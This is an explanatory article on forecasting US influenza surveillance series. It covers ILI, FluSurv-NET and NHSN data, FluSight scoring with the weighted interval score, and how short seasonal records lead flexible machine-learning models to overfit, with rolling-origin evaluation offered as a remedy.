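# Machine-learning forecasts of influenza and the risk of overfitting short surveillance series

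## What do influenza surveillance data record, and how are forecasts of them scored?

Influenza forecasters estimate how much influenza a place will have over the coming weeks by extending a surveillance series, a sequence of regular, usually weekly, counts or rates from a public health monitoring system. Their methods range from a one-line formula to a deep neural network. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects the main series. It has also run a forecasting challenge called FluSight in every season but one since 2013–14. Academic, industry and government teams submit predictions each week, and CDC scores them once the outcomes are known.

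In mid-November, a hospital planner deciding how many beds and nurses to hold for influenza patients in December can draw on the first weeks of the current season and a few past winters. The published forecasts are imprecise. On 11 November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions nationally for the week ending 28 November. By the end of the month, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) gave a range of 10,900 to 41,400 for the week ending 12 December. Whether a better model could narrow that fourfold range depends first on what each data series counts and how many winters it covers.

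### Four ways of counting influenza

Influenza-like illness (ILI) is defined by symptoms, so it includes illnesses caused by other viruses, among them rhinovirus, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and the virus behind COVID-19. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* describes ILINet, the network that counts ILI visits. Each week about 4,000 outpatient providers report how many patients they saw with a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) plus a cough or sore throat, and how many they saw in total. CDC publishes the ILI visits as a percentage of all visits, weighting each state by its population. The record begins before the 2009 influenza pandemic, which makes it long for this field. Before 2021–22, however, the definition excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza, so the percentages before and after that change do not measure quite the same thing.

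ILI+ is meant to exclude illness caused by other viruses. Laboratories report each week how many respiratory specimens they tested for influenza and how many were positive. Multiplying the ILI percentage by the positive share gives an estimate of the proportion of outpatient visits in which the patient has influenza. If 5% of visits are for ILI and 20% of specimens are positive, ILI+ is 1%. *Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* forecasts ILI+ because its curves follow the dynamics of epidemic equations more closely than raw ILI does. The estimate is rough because the patients doctors test are not a random sample of everyone with a fever and a cough.

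The Influenza Hospitalization Surveillance Network (FluSurv-NET) counts hospital patients with a positive influenza test. It covers more than 90 counties in 14 states, about a tenth of the US population, and reports a weekly hospitalization rate per 100,000 residents. Its records start in 2003–04 for children and 2005–06 for adults.

Hospital admissions reported to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN) come closest to what the planner needs. All acute care and critical access hospitals must report every week, and the network provides patient counts for every state. A patient counts as a new influenza admission if they tested positive on arrival or in the previous 14 days.

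NHSN's weakness is its short, interrupted record. The data begin in August 2020, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the documentation kept by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. Hospitals did not have to report influenza until 2 February 2022 (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). That mandate lapsed at the end of April 2024, and reporting was voluntary until a new one began that November.

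The first two seasons in the NHSN data are also poor guides to an ordinary winter. Very little influenza circulated in 2020–21, and activity in 2021–22 peaked as late as April to June. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a forecasting model of the same name built for the 2023–24 season, counts only one earlier season in the data with a typical seasonal pattern. As of November 2026 there are four, from 2022–23 to 2025–26, and they are not much alike. National admissions peaked at 26,600 a week in early December 2022. In 2025–26 they passed 40,000 a week and peaked in the last week of December, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026).

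CDC works around the gap by comparing a state's latest NHSN admissions figure with historical thresholds from the older network, FluSurv-NET, to label current admissions as low or high.

### Where the noise comes from

A surveillance week runs from Sunday to Saturday. Hospitals and clinics report their numbers by the following Tuesday, a preliminary NHSN figure comes out on Wednesday, and a more complete one follows on Friday or Saturday. A forecast made on Wednesday therefore uses a count for a week that ended four days earlier, and that count is probably a little low.

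Later corrections are mostly small. Delphi found that a fifth of the values issued for the preceding two months were revisions of earlier ones, usually upward. The median gap between the highest and lowest figures given for the same week was 2%. Occasionally a revision raises a value from 10 to 100. Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of state-level updates in 2021–22, and 83% in 2022–23, changed the count by fewer than ten admissions. Even small revisions matter for testing, because a model tested on the final figures uses information that nobody had on the day of the forecast.

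Missing hospital reports can distort the data more than late ones. In the week of the November 2026 forecast, CDC listed 30 states, along with Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, where fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data. A change in the number of reporting hospitals can also be mistaken for a change in influenza. When reporting became mandatory in February 2022, recorded admissions rose partly because more hospitals were reporting, at a time when influenza was also rising.

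Changes in testing have a similar effect over longer periods. FluSurv-NET and NHSN include only patients who test positive, so more testing, or a more sensitive test, produces more recorded influenza from the same epidemic. Ray and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each season's FluSurv-NET rates by a factor derived from CDC's estimates of total influenza hospitalizations. The factors were generally larger for the earlier seasons, when the network missed more cases. Two decades of better testing would appear as a rise in the disease in a model fitted to the uncorrected rates.

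Holidays distort the outpatient percentages. Over Christmas many clinics close and patients put off check-ups, so people with a fever make up a larger share of the remaining visits, and the ILI percentage can rise without any more people falling ill. National hospital admissions peaked around Christmas in two recent seasons, in the week ending 30 December 2023, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, and in the week ending 27 December 2025. With so few winters on record, nobody can tell from the series alone how much of a late-December peak is due to the virus and how much to the holiday.

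Finally, admissions vary by chance. When very little influenza was circulating (under 2% of specimens positive), CDC found that national admissions changed by an average of 253 from one week to the next, with a standard deviation of 438. It now treats any weekly change smaller than the sum of these figures, 691, as no change.

### The FluSight task

FluSight teams forecast ILI percentages up to 2019–20 and have forecast hospital admissions since 2021–22 (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*). Under the 2025–26 rules in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams must submit forecasts by 11 p.m. Eastern time each Wednesday, the day the new NHSN figures appear. They predict admissions in the current week and each of the next three for every state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole, though they may skip places or weeks.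 That season, 34 teams submitted forecasts from 53 models.

The forecast origin is the date a forecast is made, here the Wednesday, and no later data may be used. The horizon is the number of weeks from the origin to the predicted week. FluSight now numbers its horizons 0 to 3, while evaluations of the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons number the same four weeks 1 to 4. Horizon 0 is still a forecast because the newest data end on the previous Saturday.

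A single number per week is of limited use to a planner who has to weigh the risk of empty beds against the risk of too few. CDC therefore asks for 23 quantiles for each place and horizon. The forecaster gives admissions a 90% chance of being at or below the 0.9 quantile, for instance. The levels are 0.01, 0.025, 0.975, 0.99 and every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central intervals, so that the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles enclose the 95% interval. A complete weekly submission for 53 places and four horizons contains 4,876 numbers.

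CDC also computes a simple baseline forecast for comparison with the others. Its median is last week's count at all four horizons. To build the uncertainty band, CDC takes every past one-week change in the state's series, with both a plus and a minus sign, smooths the resulting distribution and cuts off values that would imply negative admissions. The baseline does not account for trend, season or epidemiology, but many submitted models have scored worse.

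### The models

Autoregression predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few, so the modeller estimates only the weights. A mechanistic model uses equations to describe how people move from susceptible to infectious to recovered as an infection spreads, and the modeller fits quantities such as the transmission rate to the data. Predictive Science, a company that takes part in FluSight, adds a compartment for hospitalized patients to this kind of model and lets the reproduction number (how many people one case infects) vary over time.

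Gradient boosting sums the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The method does not account for the order of observations in time, so the modeller supplies inputs such as recent values, recent slopes and the week of the season.

Recurrent neural networks process a series one week at a time, carrying an internal state forward. The two common kinds, long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add adjustable gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Transformers, the design behind large language models, process many weeks at once and compute how much weight to give each past week. Some are pretrained on large collections of other time series. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tests such models on both ILI and influenza admissions.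 One Health Trust's *Respiratory Illness Forecasts* use another deep design, a convolutional network joined to a forecasting network called N-BEATS.

In practice, types of forecasting model overlap, and CDC's labels do not separate them cleanly. In its 2023–24 evaluation, CDC sorted models by keywords in the teams' own descriptions. It put a model in the artificial intelligence and machine learning group if the description included "neural" or "lightGBM", but also if it included "Bayesian", which describes many conventional statistical models. One model could carry several labels. This weakens any comparison of "AI" with "statistical" entries that relies on these labels.

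### Scoring a forecast made of quantiles

CDC's main measure is the weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better. Its building block is the quantile score. For a forecast value q at level α and an observed value y,

QS = α × (y − q) if y is above q, and QS = (1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At the 0.75 quantile level, the penalty is 0.75 for each admission the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each admission it is too high. Because shortfalls are penalized three times as heavily, the average penalty is smallest when the forecast is the value that the outcome has a one in four chance of exceeding, which is the true 0.75 quantile. The same holds at every level, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

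The WIS is the average of the doubled quantile scores over all K levels:

WIS = (1/K) × Σ 2 × QS

The doubling makes the median's contribution equal to its absolute error. For example, a forecast might have only three quantiles, 80, 100 and 130 admissions at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, when 150 patients are actually admitted.

| Level | Forecast | Shortfall | Quantile score | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
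| 0.25 | 80 | 70 | 0.25 × 70 = 17.5 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 20 | 0.75 × 20 = 15 | 30 |

The doubled scores add up to 115, and a third of that is about 38.3. The unit is still admissions.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same score can be calculated from intervals by adding a penalty for the width of each interval to penalties for how far the outcome misses. In the example, the width of the 80-to-130 interval accounts for 8.3 points and the misses for the other 30. A more confident forecast of 95, 100 and 105 would score 48.3 with 150 admissions, which is ten points worse. If there had been 105 admissions, it would have scored 3.3, better than the wider forecast's 10.

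The weighted interval score (WIS) grows only in proportion to how far a forecast misses the observed value. The logarithmic score, which FluSight used in various forms when it forecast influenza-like illness (ILI), depends on the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome, and it becomes infinitely bad if that probability was zero. Bracher and colleagues prefer the WIS for epidemics in which large surprises are likely, though they grant that a user for whom a single bad miss would be very harmful might want the logarithmic score.

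Interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's intervals, is a separate check on whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. 95% intervals should contain 95% of outcomes. Mathis and colleagues found that in 2022–23 the baseline's 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes one week ahead and 70% four weeks ahead, so even this crude forecast had intervals that were too narrow. Coverage is not enough on its own, because extremely wide intervals would contain every outcome. Seasonal averages also hide the worst weeks. At four weeks ahead, the coverage of CDC's ensemble (the median of the submitted forecasts) fell to 15% in one week of that season.

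Raw WIS values are hard to compare across seasons. With the same method, the baseline averaged 17.0 in 2021–22 and 67.7 in 2022–23 because there was more influenza in the second season. Relative WIS adjusts for this by dividing a model's score by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline. Skipped forecasts also distort comparisons, since a team that skipped the peak would be scored on easier weeks. To correct for this, Ray and colleagues take each pair of models and compute the ratio of their average scores on the forecasts that both submitted. They then take the geometric mean of a model's ratios against all the other models and divide it by the baseline's own geometric mean to get the relative WIS.

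CDC also takes the natural logarithm of forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue for this in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 admissions in a large state and gets 1,500, and expects 10 in a small state and gets 15. On raw counts, the large state's error is a hundred times as large, though both forecasts were too low by the same proportion. On the log scale, each is off by about 0.41, so the ranking of forecasts is no longer determined by the large states.

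They also argue that because epidemics grow multiplicatively, a forecast is essentially an estimate of a growth rate. Suppose a state has 100 admissions now and they grow at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week for three weeks, to 182. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.1 would predict 135 and miss by 47, while one who assumed 0.3 would predict 246 and miss by 64. Both misjudged the growth rate by the same amount, but the low guess has the smaller error when measured in admissions. On a natural log scale, both errors are 0.3. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts using logarithms, the rankings changed, because models were penalised more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak.

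There is still a good case for scoring forecasts on plain counts, because planners need to know how many beds to provide. Bracher and colleagues regard the extra weight on large numbers as useful because it directs attention to the places and weeks that matter most for public health. The choice of scale often changes little, and in both seasons that Mathis and colleagues examined, the same five models scored best on either scale. For lower-ranked models, though, it can change whether a model beats the baseline. In 2022–23, one mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins University had a relative WIS of 1.88 on plain counts, far worse than the baseline, but 0.82 on the log scale, which is better than the baseline.

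## Why do a few seasons of data make flexible models overfit?

A flexible model can fit a few past winters almost exactly, including features that arose by chance and will not recur. Fitting these chance features is called overfitting, and it makes the model's error on new data higher than that of a more constrained model. For example, if admissions peaked in the last week of December in two winters out of three, a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit a special effect for that week, even if the timing was a coincidence.

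Google Flu Trends estimated influenza activity from internet searches. According to *Dynamic Virtual Graph Significance Networks for Predicting Influenza* (2021), its algorithm was prone to overfitting seasonal search terms unrelated to influenza, such as "high school basketball". The basketball and influenza seasons both fall in winter, so a few years of data give little basis for separating searches that reflect illness from searches that follow the calendar.

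### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the outcome is y = f(x) + ε. Here x is the information available at the forecast origin, f is the true average relation between x and the outcome, and ε is noise with variance σ². Now imagine fitting the same kind of model to many alternative training sets of the same size, each with different noise. The forecasts for a given x would vary from one fit to the next. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, start from the standard way of splitting up the expected error:

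expected squared error = σ² + (average forecast − f(x))² + variance of the forecasts

No model can remove the noise variance σ². The middle term is the square of the bias, which is systematic error that arises, for instance, when a model is too rigid to follow f. The variance measures how much a forecast would change from one training set to another. More flexible models usually have lower bias and higher variance, while more data lowers the variance.

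Suppose a forecaster has three past seasons of 52 weeks, or 156 values, and predicts each week of the next season with the average of the three past values for that week. This is a least-squares fit with 52 parameters. If the noise is independent from week to week and has variance σ², the average of three values has a variance of σ²/3. The new value adds its own noise variance of σ², so the expected squared error is 1.33σ², a third more than the noise alone would produce.

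The same model's expected squared error on the training data is 0.67σ², half its expected error on new data, because each past value is part of the average that predicts it and pulls that average towards itself. In general, a least-squares model with p parameters and n observations has an expected training error of (1 − p/n)σ² and an expected error of (1 + p/n)σ² on new outcomes at the same inputs, provided the model can represent f.

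The forecaster could instead fit a smooth seasonal curve with five parameters (a constant and two pairs of sine and cosine terms). This curve has very low variance but may be biased because it cannot follow a sharp Christmas peak. The table gives expected squared errors in units of σ², where B is the curve's average squared bias.

| Training data | Model | Training error | New-season error |
|---|---|---|---|
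| 3 seasons | 52 weekly averages | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 seasons | 5-term smooth curve | 0.97 + B | 1.03 + B |
| 10 seasons | 52 weekly averages | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 10 seasons | 5-term smooth curve | 0.99 + B | 1.01 + B |

Anyone choosing by training error would always pick the weekly averages. But with three seasons, the smooth curve forecasts better if B is below 0.30. With ten seasons, the threshold falls to 0.09, so a real Christmas peak is much more likely to justify the extra parameters.

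With a single season, the 52 weekly "averages" are that season's values, so the training error is zero and the expected error on the next season is 2σ². Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that every model that reproduces its training values exactly has this expected error when the same inputs recur, however many parameters it has. Forecasters who relied on hospital admissions alone were close to this position in autumn 2023, because they had one typical season on record.

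### When the example is too optimistic

The calculation assumes a fixed design, meaning that future inputs are the same as past ones. That is true of the week of the year, but not of last week's admissions or their recent slope, which never repeat exactly. Rosset and Tibshirani show that for normally distributed inputs and a correct linear model, new inputs add (σ²p/n) × (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the expected error. With 156 observations, that raises the error from 1.33 to 1.50 for a model with 52 inputs, and by only about 0.001 for a model with five.

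Sparse data can also make a flexible model more biased. Curth illustrates this with nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the past cases most similar to the present one. The method is most flexible when it uses only the closest case. In a simulation with 100 training cases and five inputs, averaging several neighbours gave lower bias as well as lower variance, because even the closest case was not very similar to the one being predicted. An influenza forecaster looking for similar past winters has far fewer than 100 to search.

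Assuming independent noise is more harmful. Weeks in the same winter share a dominant virus, level of population immunity and testing habits, so their departures from the average season are correlated. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, describe such data with a random intercept, a shift shared by all observations in a group. For influenza, the noise in week w of season s is then the sum of b, drawn once per season, and e, drawn every week.

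Suppose b accounts for 60% of the noise variance. Leaving bias aside, the smooth curve's training error falls from 0.97 to 0.79 and its new-season error rises from 1.03 to 1.21. Fitting the curve to 156 weeks averages out the weekly noise well, but b has only three values to average, one per season. The errors for the weekly averages don't change, because that model averages only three seasons in either case. A constrained model can therefore also fit past seasons better than it will predict the next one, though in this example it still has the lower new-season error if its bias is small.

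Standard corrections for overfitting don't solve this problem. Mallows' Cp estimates the error on new data by adding 2pσ²/n to the training error, which here gives 0.85 instead of 1.21. *Trees-Based Models for Correlated Data* (2021) warns that Cp, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and even cross-validation are biased in some settings with correlated data. In cross-validation, the modeller repeatedly holds out part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores it on the held-out part. If the held-out weeks are chosen at random, the training data still contain other weeks from the same winter. Those weeks carry information about that winter's b, but next winter will have a new b.

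Rabinowicz and Rosset show that cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out data have the same statistical relation to the training data as future data will. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the criterion to any error measure and apply their correction to deep networks. To estimate how a model will do in a new season, a forecaster therefore has to hold out whole seasons, and a three-season record provides only three.

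Weeks in the same influenza season share the epidemic's timing as well as its overall level. When an epidemic runs two weeks early, admissions stay above the seasonal average for weeks as it grows, then below the average for weeks as it declines. A flexible model can fit these long runs as if they were a recurring pattern.

### How much information a series holds

If admissions are far above normal this week, they will probably be high next week too, so next week's figure adds little new information. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, conclude that a time series contains less information than its number of data points suggests. The effective sample size, which corrects for this, is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

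There is a simple formula for a first-order autoregressive series, in which each week's departure from the mean is ρ times the previous week's plus fresh noise. For a long series with n values and variance σ², the variance of the average is about

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The average of m independent values would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

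m ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Five years of weekly data contain 260 values. If the correlation between consecutive weeks, ρ, is 0.9, they determine the average about as well as 14 independent values would. If ρ is 0.95, they determine it only about as well as 7 would.

The effective sample size depends on what the modeller wants to estimate. The same 260 weeks are enough to estimate ρ quite precisely, with a standard error of about 0.03, because every pair of neighbouring weeks gives another example of how one week leads to the next. This favours small autoregressions at short horizons. The effective sample is much smaller for the peak week and peak height, because each season supplies only one value of each. Five years of data contain five peaks, and the hospital admissions data contain four since the pandemic disruption ended. Adding data from other states helps less than one might expect from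 the number of states, because neighbouring states usually have the same epidemic at about the same time.

Set against this, even a small neural network is enormous. Take a recurrent network of the LSTM type, with one layer of 64 units and a single input, such as last week's admissions. It computes four quantities for each unit: three gates and a candidate for its new state. Each of the four needs 64 weights for the input, 64 × 64 weights for the units' previous outputs and 64 constants. The recurrent layer therefore has

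4 × (64 + 4,096 + 64) = 16,896 parameters

or 65 for every week in a five-year series.

### Why the parameter count does not settle the matter

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how a model will generalize, so the LSTM's large count doesn't by itself show that it will forecast badly. In the three-season example, suppose B is 0.30, so that the weekly averages and the smooth curve have the same expected error of 1.33. Moving each weekly average halfway towards the smooth curve keeps half of the true departures from the curve and half of the noise in them. Because errors are squared, the squared bias and the extra variance each fall to a quarter of their former size, about 0.075, and the expected error drops to 1.18. The forecast still uses 52 fitted numbers, but it has a lower expected error than both the model with 52 free parameters and the model with five.

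Statisticians describe this with the effective number of parameters, which is the sum of each fitted value's sensitivity to its own observation. It is 52 for the weekly averages, 5 for the curve and 28.5 for the compromise. Restraining a model in this way is called regularization, and three methods of doing it are common in neural networks.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the training error equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero and usually makes the forecast less sensitive to its inputs. In linear regression, the same penalty gives ridge regression. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on one fragile combination of them. With early stopping, the modeller tracks the error on held-out data and stops training when that error no longer improves, usually before the network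 has fitted all the noise.

Double descent is another reason to distrust parameter counts. When a modeller adds parameters, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as the bias–variance argument predicts. It peaks near the point where the model can first fit every training value exactly, and then it can fall again. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) traces the effect in simple linear models back to 1995, although the name dates from 2019.

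Linear regression shows how this can happen. With as many parameters as observations, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and those coefficients often have to be very large to reproduce the noise. With more parameters than observations, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the modeller can choose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The extra parameters allow smaller coefficients because the noise is spread over more of them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that larger models in this second descent can be more compressible, and so in a sense simpler, than smaller ones that fit the training data equally well.

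In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) study economic series, which, like influenza surveillance series, are short and correlated over time. They find double descent in all four series they use as illustrations, including inflation and unemployment. For an exact fit to be harmless, a few strong common factors must carry most of the signal, and the remaining variation must be spread evenly over many more weak components than there are time points. Economic datasets usually have too few series to meet the second condition, with 100 to 200 series and 200 to 700 time points.

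Carriero and colleagues generated artificial copies of their predictors. They prove that as the number of copies grows, the method becomes a form of ridge regression that weights past periods by their similarity to the present. The method beat a standard factor model for 92–99% of monthly series. In their view, overparameterization helps only when it builds in a suitable form of regularization. This supports using large models with well-chosen regularization, but gives no reason to expect a large network to forecast influenza well from four seasons of data without it.

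Other work also limits the argument from double descent. Curth and colleagues earlier replotted several non-neural examples of double descent against the effective number of parameters and recovered the ordinary U-shaped curve. Curth also shows that a second descent cannot occur when future inputs exactly repeat past ones, so a network whose only input is the week of the year could not benefit from it. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) includes a case where the error descends twice but is lowest for a model that does not fit the training data exactly. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent is no longer expected under common training practices such as early stopping.

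Double descent can also occur over training time, and it has been observed on ILI data. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and colleagues (2023) trained three transformers, Informer, FEDformer and Autoformer, for up to 1,000 passes through the data instead of the usual ten or fewer. They also stopped reducing the learning rate after the fifth pass. On the ILI data, Informer's held-out error fell, rose and fell again. The longer training lowered FEDformer's test error at all four horizons, for example from 3.23 to 2.63 at 24 weeks, but raised the errors of Autoformer and Informer at three of the four. Early stopping can therefore end training too soon, but training for longer may not lower the error. The horizons tested, 24 to 60 weeks, are also far longer than FluSight's.

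### Tuning uses up seasons

Tuning regularization requires held-out data, which is a bigger problem for influenza than for most uses of deep learning. Training error is a poor guide to the strength of the weight decay, the dropout rate or when to stop training, because it nearly always favours less regularization. Weeks within a season are correlated, so the held-out data must come from seasons the model was not fitted to. Once a season has guided these choices, its error is no longer a fair estimate of future error, so the final test needs another season, and a four-season series has only two left for training.

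*DeformTime* (2024) tests a transformer on influenza in England and US regions, using the nine seasons before each test season. From the last three of these, it sets aside 60-day periods for tuning, one around the onset of an epidemic, one around a peak and one after a peak. This leaves more data for training than holding out three whole seasons, but the tuning then depends on one onset and one peak. The same approach is not possible with hospital admissions, because nine comparable seasons do not exist.

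Some studies report that overfitting was not a problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting influenza-like illness trends based on sentinel surveillance data in China*, trained a GRU network and two statistical models on 312 weeks of ILI data from each of eight places. They tested each model on the following 52 weeks, then repeated the process, moving both periods forward one week at a time, for 53 tests in all. They concluded that all the models had low risks of overfitting. But neighbouring test periods share 51 of their 52 weeks, and all 53 together cover only two years. The results show that six years of data can be enough for a network to give usable forecasts in two particular years. In those years, a conventional time-series model, ARMA–GARCH, was still more accurate than the network.

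Broader comparisons also disagree. *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (2025) found deep networks more accurate than two classical methods on influenza A. *EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark of many epidemic datasets, found that several deep architectures failed to generalize across datasets and that networks pretrained on other time series were the most stable.

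### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory offers guarantees of a kind for correlated data. The bounds that McDonald and colleagues derived for autoregressions in 2011 have this form, and hold with a chosen probability such as 95%:

error on new data ≤ training error + complexity term + confidence term

The complexity term reflects how well the class of models can fit pure noise. If a class can fit any data, a good fit to past seasons is no evidence that it will forecast well. The confidence term shrinks as the effective sample size grows. The method finds this size by cutting the series into blocks and using only those far enough apart to be almost independent.

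McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2012), in *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, extend this to a wider class of models and apply it to real data. A record of 12,541 daily returns on IBM shares had an effective size of 538. A volatility model had a slightly lower training error than predicting the mean (1.44 versus 1.51), but a higher bound on its future error (15.92 versus 12.63). For 245 quarters of US economic data, the effective size was about 25. A standard economic model with 11 parameters had a training error of 0.046, and the bound on its future error was 2.29, about 50 times as large.

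The bound of 2.29 is a worst case, so the economic model's real error could be far lower. But 25 effective observations cannot rule out a very large error, even for a model with 11 parameters. An influenza record with four or five peaks gives even less assurance.

The bounds also assume that the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and that distant observations are nearly independent. *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2011) removes the second assumption but keeps the first. Weekly influenza data are not stationary, because they behave differently in January and July. A modeller could treat each whole season as one observation, but this would reduce n to the number of seasons. The seasons would also have to keep coming from the same process, which has changed twice since 2009.

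### Overfitting and distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the process that produces the data changes between a model's training and its use. In 2009 a new H1N1 virus caused a pandemic that peaked in the United States in October, well before the usual season. In 2020–21 influenza almost disappeared while COVID-19 precautions were in force, and the effects lasted beyond that winter. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2022–23 season in the United States peaked significantly earlier than the previous five, and that low exposure to the virus and waning immunity had made influenza harder to predict.

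These failures come from distribution shift, not excess flexibility. Even a five-term seasonal curve fitted to the winters before COVID-19 would have forecast an ordinary season for 2020–21 and been badly wrong. Another ten ordinary winters of training data would not have helped. In the error formula, overfitting raises the variance while f stays the same, whereas distribution shift changes f or produces inputs unlike any in the training data.

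One response is to leave abnormal seasons out of the training data. For Flusion, Ray and colleagues omitted 2008–09 and 2009–10 because of the H1N1 pandemic, and 2020–21 and 2021–22 because COVID-19 had suppressed influenza. This is reasonable if the coming season is ordinary, but it shortens the record and removes the only examples of how far a season can depart from the usual course.

To tell overfitting from distribution shift, a modeller can start with only the older seasons, fitting the model to all but one, scoring it on the omitted season, and repeating this for each season. If the model overfits, its errors on the omitted seasons are well above its training errors, and stronger regularization or a simpler model reduces them. Under distribution shift, errors on the omitted older seasons stay low and then jump in the new season, for both simple and flexible models. The last-value baseline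 is a useful comparison because it relies so little on past seasons. If every model trained on those seasons suddenly loses its advantage over the baseline, something has probably changed. Evidence from outside the models, such as a new virus subtype, a new test or a new reporting rule, can help confirm the change.

The two problems often occur together, because a flexible model can produce wild forecasts when its inputs fall outside the range of its training data. With few seasons, they can also be impossible to tell apart. National admissions peaked far higher in 2025–26 than in 2022–23. A model trained only on the earlier season would have had no examples of admissions that high, and one season isn't enough to tell whether such a difference is a change in the process or ordinary variation between winters.

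## How does rolling-origin evaluation test a forecasting model?

Rolling-origin evaluation tests a model on past seasons as if each forecast were made in real time. The modeller picks a past date as the forecast origin, fits the model to data from before that date and scores its forecasts against what happened next. The modeller then moves the origin forward and repeats the process. In finance the method is called walk-forward validation, and many programmers call it time series cross-validation.

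In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) reviewed the choices involved in designing such tests. Forecasting researchers had not formally analysed these choices before. Tashman concluded that tests on a single series are more efficient and reliable when forecasters use many origins instead of one, re-estimate the model's coefficients as the origin moves, and use several test periods.

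### The procedure

1. Choose the first forecast origin, late enough that the earlier data can train the model.
2. Fit the model using only data available at that origin.
3. Forecast every horizon.
4. Record each forecast's score, such as its WIS, along with the baseline's score for the same week.
5. Move the origin forward one week, add the newly reported data and refit the model.
6. Repeat until the record ends, then average the scores separately for each horizon.

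The separate averages matter because a single one can hide a loss in the current week behind a gain three weeks ahead.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong at longer horizons. A training pair consists of inputs up to some week and a target, the later value that the model should predict from them. The modeller may use a pair only if its target was already on record at the origin. If the last input week is s, the target lies k weeks later and the newest observed week is T, the condition is

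s + k ≤ T

For a forecast made on Wednesday 7 January 2026, the newest admissions figure covers the week ending 3 January, and horizon 3 is the week ending 31 January, four weeks later. The latest training pair the modeller can use for that horizon has inputs up to 6 December and the week ending 3 January as its target. A pair with inputs up to 13 December would have the week ending 10 January as its target, and that week is not over yet. A program that selects pairs by the date of their inputs would let in three such targets from after the origin. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, gives the same rule for financial forecasts, requiring a gap between training and test data as long as the period the forecast covers. Scaling constants, such as a state's average admissions, must also come from data before the origin.

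### Windows and refitting

With an expanding window, the training data start at the beginning of the record and grow as the origin moves. A sliding window has a fixed length, so the modeller drops the oldest data as new data come in. *DeformTime*, for example, uses a nine-season window that slides forward one season at a time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, note that forecasters usually choose a sliding window when old data are no longer relevant.

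The length of a sliding window matters a great deal for influenza. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), a benchmark of epidemic forecasting models, trains them on the latest 100 observations. For weekly data, that is less than two years and usually includes two winter peaks. An expanding window is the safer default for a short surveillance series, unless the older data measure something different, as the ILI percentages did before the definition changed.

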